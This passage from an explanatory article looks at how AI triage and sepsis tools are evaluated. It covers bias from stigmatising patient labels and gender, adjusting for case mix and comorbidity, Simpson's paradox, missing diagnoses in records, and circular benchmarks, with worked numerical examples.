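The team then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate and repeated the comparison. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. A label for frequent emergency visits lowered the priority of some of these patients in every model and at both hospitals, and reversed a correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies reversed one in up to 9.5%.

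Those are the worst results for any model, and some of the reversals may be noise, since Benning and colleagues found that models can change their answers even when the record is unchanged. The comparison between neutral and stigmatising wording is therefore better evidence. The stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

Some of the paired wordings differ in more than tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient is in more medical danger, from overdose and from infections that injecting can cause. A model that gives this patient lower priority is making a worse mistake than one that only reacts to rude language. Another pair also differs in its facts, contrasting an established patient who has several chronic conditions with one who has made 17 visits in a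 year.

The researchers edited the frequent-visitor label in the record, but the outcome was still the real patient's. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other people with the same complaint and pulse, a model that ranks them lower could be right on average, yet every reversal in this test would count against it. Researchers could check whether they do by following real frequent visitors.

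Even that check could mislead if staff treat these patients differently. In *Experiences providing care to patients with mental health conditions*, staff at a Jerusalem emergency department described psychiatric patients waiting longer at triage. One nurse compared those who come often to the boy who cried wolf, and said staff had stopped putting in drips or taking blood from them. A label based on the care patients received would make these patients look less ill than they were, and a model trained on it would learn to make them wait. Basu (2026) argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that sorting patients is legitimate only as far as it follows medical need, and a label shaped by the staff's reluctance doesn't follow it.

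Alexander reports that adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. The results varied a lot between models, so this finding may not hold for other systems. Jarrett recommends testing each system against real outcomes before a hospital uses it.

The patient's stated gender made a large difference to triage in a test that used a written case instead of real patients. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same symptoms (a persistent headache, blurred vision, other visual disturbances and morning nausea) and changed only the patient's age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young women to the emergency department in 6.7% of runs and men of the same age in 96.7%. The figures for women and men were 6.7% and 66.7% with GPT-5.4-mini, and 0% and 23.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference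 disappeared at age 65.

The models mostly diagnosed the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause that mainly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they still listed a tumour or other growth as a possible diagnosis. The women's diagnosis is statistically reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a tumour, and the condition can permanently damage sight. Wong concludes that a triage system should judge urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis. Scoring the models against deaths and intensive care admissions might not expose this mistake, because a woman who lost her sight after waiting a week for an appointment would count as correctly triaged.

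## Using comorbidity and severity to compare AI systems fairly

A comorbidity index can describe the patients on whom researchers tested a system, though it can't determine who should be seen first. The right answer has to come from a separate reference standard, which might be a physician's judgement or a later stay in intensive care. Researchers can use the index, or severity of illness on arrival, to sort the test patients into groups of patients who are roughly equally hard to triage. Without such a description, a reader comparing two published error rates can't tell whether one tool is better or just had easier patients.

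### Two tools at two hospitals

Suppose one hospital tests triage tool A and another tests tool B, each on 1,000 patients and against the same reference standard. Most patients at the first hospital have high comorbidity, while most at the second have low comorbidity.

| Undertriaged | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Low comorbidity | 4 of 200 (2%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| High comorbidity | 80 of 800 (10%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
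| All patients | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

B seems to make just over half as many mistakes as A, but its error rate is higher in both comorbidity groups. This happens because both tools do worse on patients with high comorbidity, and A had four times as many of these patients. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The simplest remedy is stratified reporting, which means publishing the rate and the number of patients for each group, as the first two rows do. Direct standardisation goes a step further and combines the group rates into one figure, using the same population for every tool:

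standardised rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the standard population × tool's rate in that group)

If half of the standard population has high comorbidity, A's rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, and B's is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 12% = 7.5%. With 1,000 patients per tool, this 1.5-point gap could be due to chance. The test would need more than 3,000 patients per tool to show convincingly that A is better.

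A has the lower undertriage rate with any standard population because it is better in both groups, but the choice of population matters when each tool is better in a different group. Suppose tool C undertriages 1% of low-comorbidity patients and 13% of high-comorbidity ones. With an even mix of the two groups, its rate is 7%, which is higher than A's. At a hospital where only 20% of patients have high comorbidity, C's rate is 3.4% and A's is 3.6%. A hospital choosing a tool should therefore standardise the rates to its own mix of patients.

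Some groups are too small to give reliable rates. Researchers can then take the rates from a larger reference group and calculate an observed-to-expected ratio, as hospitals do with deaths:

expected errors = sum over groups of (tool's patients in that group × reference rate in that group)

ratio = observed errors / expected errors

Suppose nurses across the region undertriage 2.5% of low-comorbidity patients and 11% of high-comorbidity ones. They would make 200 × 0.025 + 800 × 0.11 = 93 errors on A's patients and 42 on B's. A made 84 errors, so its ratio of actual to expected errors is 0.90. B made 48, so its ratio is 1.14.

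Researchers usually replace the two groups with a regression model that estimates each patient's risk, then add up the risks to get the expected total. Darby, Davis and colleagues (2019) developed such a model from hospital discharge data in *An administrative model for benchmarking hospitals on their 30-day sepsis mortality*.

A drawback of the ratio is that it depends on each tool's mix of patients. A tool that matched the nurses on low-comorbidity patients but made 20% more errors than the nurses on the other patients would score 1.19 at A's hospital and 1.10 at B's. So although each ratio compares a tool fairly with the nurses, ratios from very different hospitals don't compare the tools fairly with each other.

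Adjusting for case mix cannot make up for different reference standards. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that one model's AUROC and warning time varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

### Case mix in published results

In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, GPT-5-mini picked the child with the more urgent recorded level in 73% of pairs. GPT-4 scored 89% on adults in Williams and colleagues' study. The gap may partly reflect the mix of pairs, rather than language models being worse at triaging children. Williams and colleagues used equal numbers of all ten combinations of levels, whereas half of the children's pairs compared level 3 with level 4, where GPT-5-mini was right only 65% of the time.

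Direct standardisation can correct for this. Giving the ten combinations equal weight in the children's results raises the figure from 73% to 81%, so about half of the 16-point gap came from the choice of pairs. The rest could come from the models, the notes or a real difference between children and adults.

The same product can also get very different scores at different hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a tool from Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical record software, on 227,091 hospital visits:

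| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median stay of sepsis patients (days) | 7.5 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |

If two companies had tested this tool under different names, one at Michigan and one at MetroHealth, the one at MetroHealth would have looked far better. The researchers think the tool did worse at Michigan and Oregon partly because both are referral centres with more complex patients. They also suspect that it detects infections acquired outside hospital better than those that begin in hospital. The versions also differed, because each site had tuned the tool to its own past patients.

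An earlier version of the tool showed a similar pattern. It did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several diseases, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The comparison covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 visits, but because it used hospital-level results, it can't show whether the tool failed on the patients with several diseases or on other patients at the same hospitals. Separate results for each comorbidity group would show which.

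### When records misdescribe the patients

All of these corrections assume that the records put patients in the right groups. Those groups may be wrong for people who struggle to get care, because a doctor can't record a disease in a patient who never comes in.

*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the medical records of 134,513 Americans with the conditions they reported in a survey. For 29 of 37 conditions, the record was more likely to lack the diagnosis if the person had delayed care or had trouble affording it. Among people who reported high blood pressure, for example, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the rest. The average effect was small, at about 1 percentage point across all conditions, or 2 points when the researchers searched only the past year's records.

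An exaggerated example shows how missing diagnoses distort a comparison. Tool A moves to a hospital where 500 of 1,000 patients have high comorbidity, and it undertriages 60 patients (10 with low comorbidity and 50 with high). With complete records, the regional nurses' rates would give 67.5 expected errors and an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.89. If only 300 of the 500 have high comorbidity recorded, the patients appear healthier than they are. The expected number then falls to 50.5 and the ratio rises to 1.19, which makes A appear worse than the nurses.

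Payment can also lead hospitals to overstate comorbidity. If the hospital had coded all 500 correctly but also labelled 200 of the healthier patients as having high comorbidity, A's ratio would be 0.71, and the tool would look better than it is because of the coding errors.

US Medicare pays private insurance plans more for members with more recorded disease. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on people in these plans in 2026 than it would if they were in the traditional programme. The two main causes are that the plans record more diagnoses and that they attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) notes that the available data often can't separate the factors behind these two causes. A researcher comparing triage tools would have the same trouble working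 out how much of a high comorbidity score to discount.

Some hospitals now use AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes, and these may be changing the codes. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, an analyst from the data company Trilliant Health reports that coding intensity rose at all six health systems the company studied. The scribes may not be the cause, and fuller notes may be more accurate. But at a hospital that introduced a scribe and a triage tool in the same year, the observed-to-expected ratio could fall even if triage had not improved.

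Comparisons over many years are especially vulnerable to changes in how conditions are recorded. The Health Foundation's *Measuring patient complexity in hospital admissions* (2018) found that one in four emergency inpatients in England had five or more recorded health conditions in 2015/16, compared with one in twenty in 2006/07. The charity concludes that patients' needs did grow, but warns that the data are collected mainly to calculate costs, don't measure severity and are coded differently over time. Some of the fivefold rise may therefore come from better record-keeping.

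### When the score arrives too late

Researchers describing test patients can use facts that the triage nurse didn't have, such as a diagnosis in another hospital's records, as long as the patient already had the disease on arrival.

The same limit rules out severity scores that depend on the first day of treatment. Suppose a tool leaves patients with infections waiting for hours, and their organs begin to fail. They would then score as severely ill on APACHE II, which would raise the expected number of deaths and hide the harm the tool had done. Vital signs from the first minutes after arrival avoid this problem.

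The tool's own score can also arrive too late. Epic's sepsis tool is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 9.8% at Emory. The researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases at every site. If the excluded patients count as missed, the tool caught 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A fair comparison has to include these patients, since someone had to make decisions about their care too.

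### When cost stands in for need

The best-known example of comorbidity exposing a hidden flaw involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for programmes of extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's programme automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

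The algorithm predicted each patient's health costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Judged by cost, it treated Black and White patients almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to have average costs of $5,147, and White patients $4,995.

The researchers then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes control and kidney function at the same scores. These measurements matter because the gap in diagnosis counts could have come from differences in coding.

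Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they faced more barriers to care and were treated differently when they got it. A system that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no algorithm can know in advance, so a retrained algorithm would probably not achieve the full increase.

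The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. This table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
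| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look similar by the usual measures of prediction, but the third selects almost twice as many Black patients as the first. Doctors corrected little of the original algorithm's bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores.

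The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with one that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Counting chronic conditions suited this programme because it was meant to manage them, but the same label would be a poor choice for an emergency queue.

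### Grading a system on its own inputs

A severity score is no longer a neutral description when researchers grade a system against it after giving the system the score or everything needed to calculate it. Suppose a benchmark gives a system a patient's vital signs and counts the patient as urgent if NEWS2 is 7 or more. A spreadsheet with the published points table would get every case right, because the benchmark tests only copying and addition.

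The overlap is often harder to spot. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient has sepsis if the SOFA score rises by at least 2 points around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected when staff take a culture and give antibiotics. The first version of Epic's tool used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise its score because a doctor had already begun to treat the infection.

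Alerts can create the overlap even if the inputs are clean. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the definition and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and found that sepsis rates did not change when the new version replaced the old one. This is only partly reassuring, because the old version's alerts could have inflated the earlier rates too.

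Their other check is more convincing. They repeated the analysis using only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). The new version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, so its predictions didn't merely reflect suspicions doctors had already acted on.

Researchers can avoid most circularity by listing every component of the reference standard and checking whether the system receives it. Some overlap is legitimate, because a system that predicts tonight's organ failure from this morning's blood pressure is making a real forecast. The overlap is circular if the system only uses that reading to calculate this morning's score. The inputs should therefore stop at the moment of decision, and the outcome should come later or from physicians who haven't seen the system's answer. Hiding the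 tool's output from staff prevents its alerts from changing the outcome. Researchers can also test a simple formula on the same cases, because a good result on a benchmark that NEWS2 can solve alone is weak evidence of an AI system's ability.

Researchers can safely give a tool a patient's comorbidities and also use them to group the results. A tool that knows a patient has kidney failure gains no unfair advantage when researchers report its errors separately for patients with kidney failure, because it isn't scored on predicting that diagnosis.

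### What recent triage studies report

Recent studies of AI triage rarely give results by comorbidity or severity group. Nedos and colleagues divided their Greek cases by clinic and by whether the patient was admitted. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports errors by urgency level, which doesn't show whether other illnesses make errors more likely. Wong and colleagues checked their sepsis results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not by comorbidity.

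An overall score can hide differences in accuracy by patient age. In the study of children, GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 89% of pairs when an infant was more urgent than an adolescent, but in only 52%, about chance, when the adolescent was more urgent.

Halıcı and colleagues' result for people with diabetes is closer to a comorbidity breakdown, but it covers only one disease and doesn't show what happens to patients who have several.

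Outside triage, *Bionic Wearable ECG with Multimodal Large Language Models* tests a system that uses a wearable heart monitor to warn of reduced blood flow to the heart. Its AUROC was 0.951 for patients with a Charlson score of 0 to 2, 0.943 for those with 3 to 5, and 0.934 for those above 5. A triage study could use the same three groups, but it should also report undertriage rates and patient numbers, because groups with similar AUROCs can still differ in missed cases.

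Zink and colleagues' model for predicting diabetes had no significant difference in AUROC between people with good and poor access to care, but it identified 66% of new cases among those with good access and only 57% among those who had delayed care. Adding self-reported conditions largely closed this gap. Only about 310 people developed diabetes, so the gap is less certain than the paper's narrow confidence intervals suggest.

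Ashour and colleagues call for calibration checks in each subgroup before hospitals use AI triage routinely. Much of the data needed already exists. The Greek hospital, for example, had vital signs for most of its patients, so a reanalysis could group those patients by how abnormal their signs were on arrival and count each model's errors in each group.
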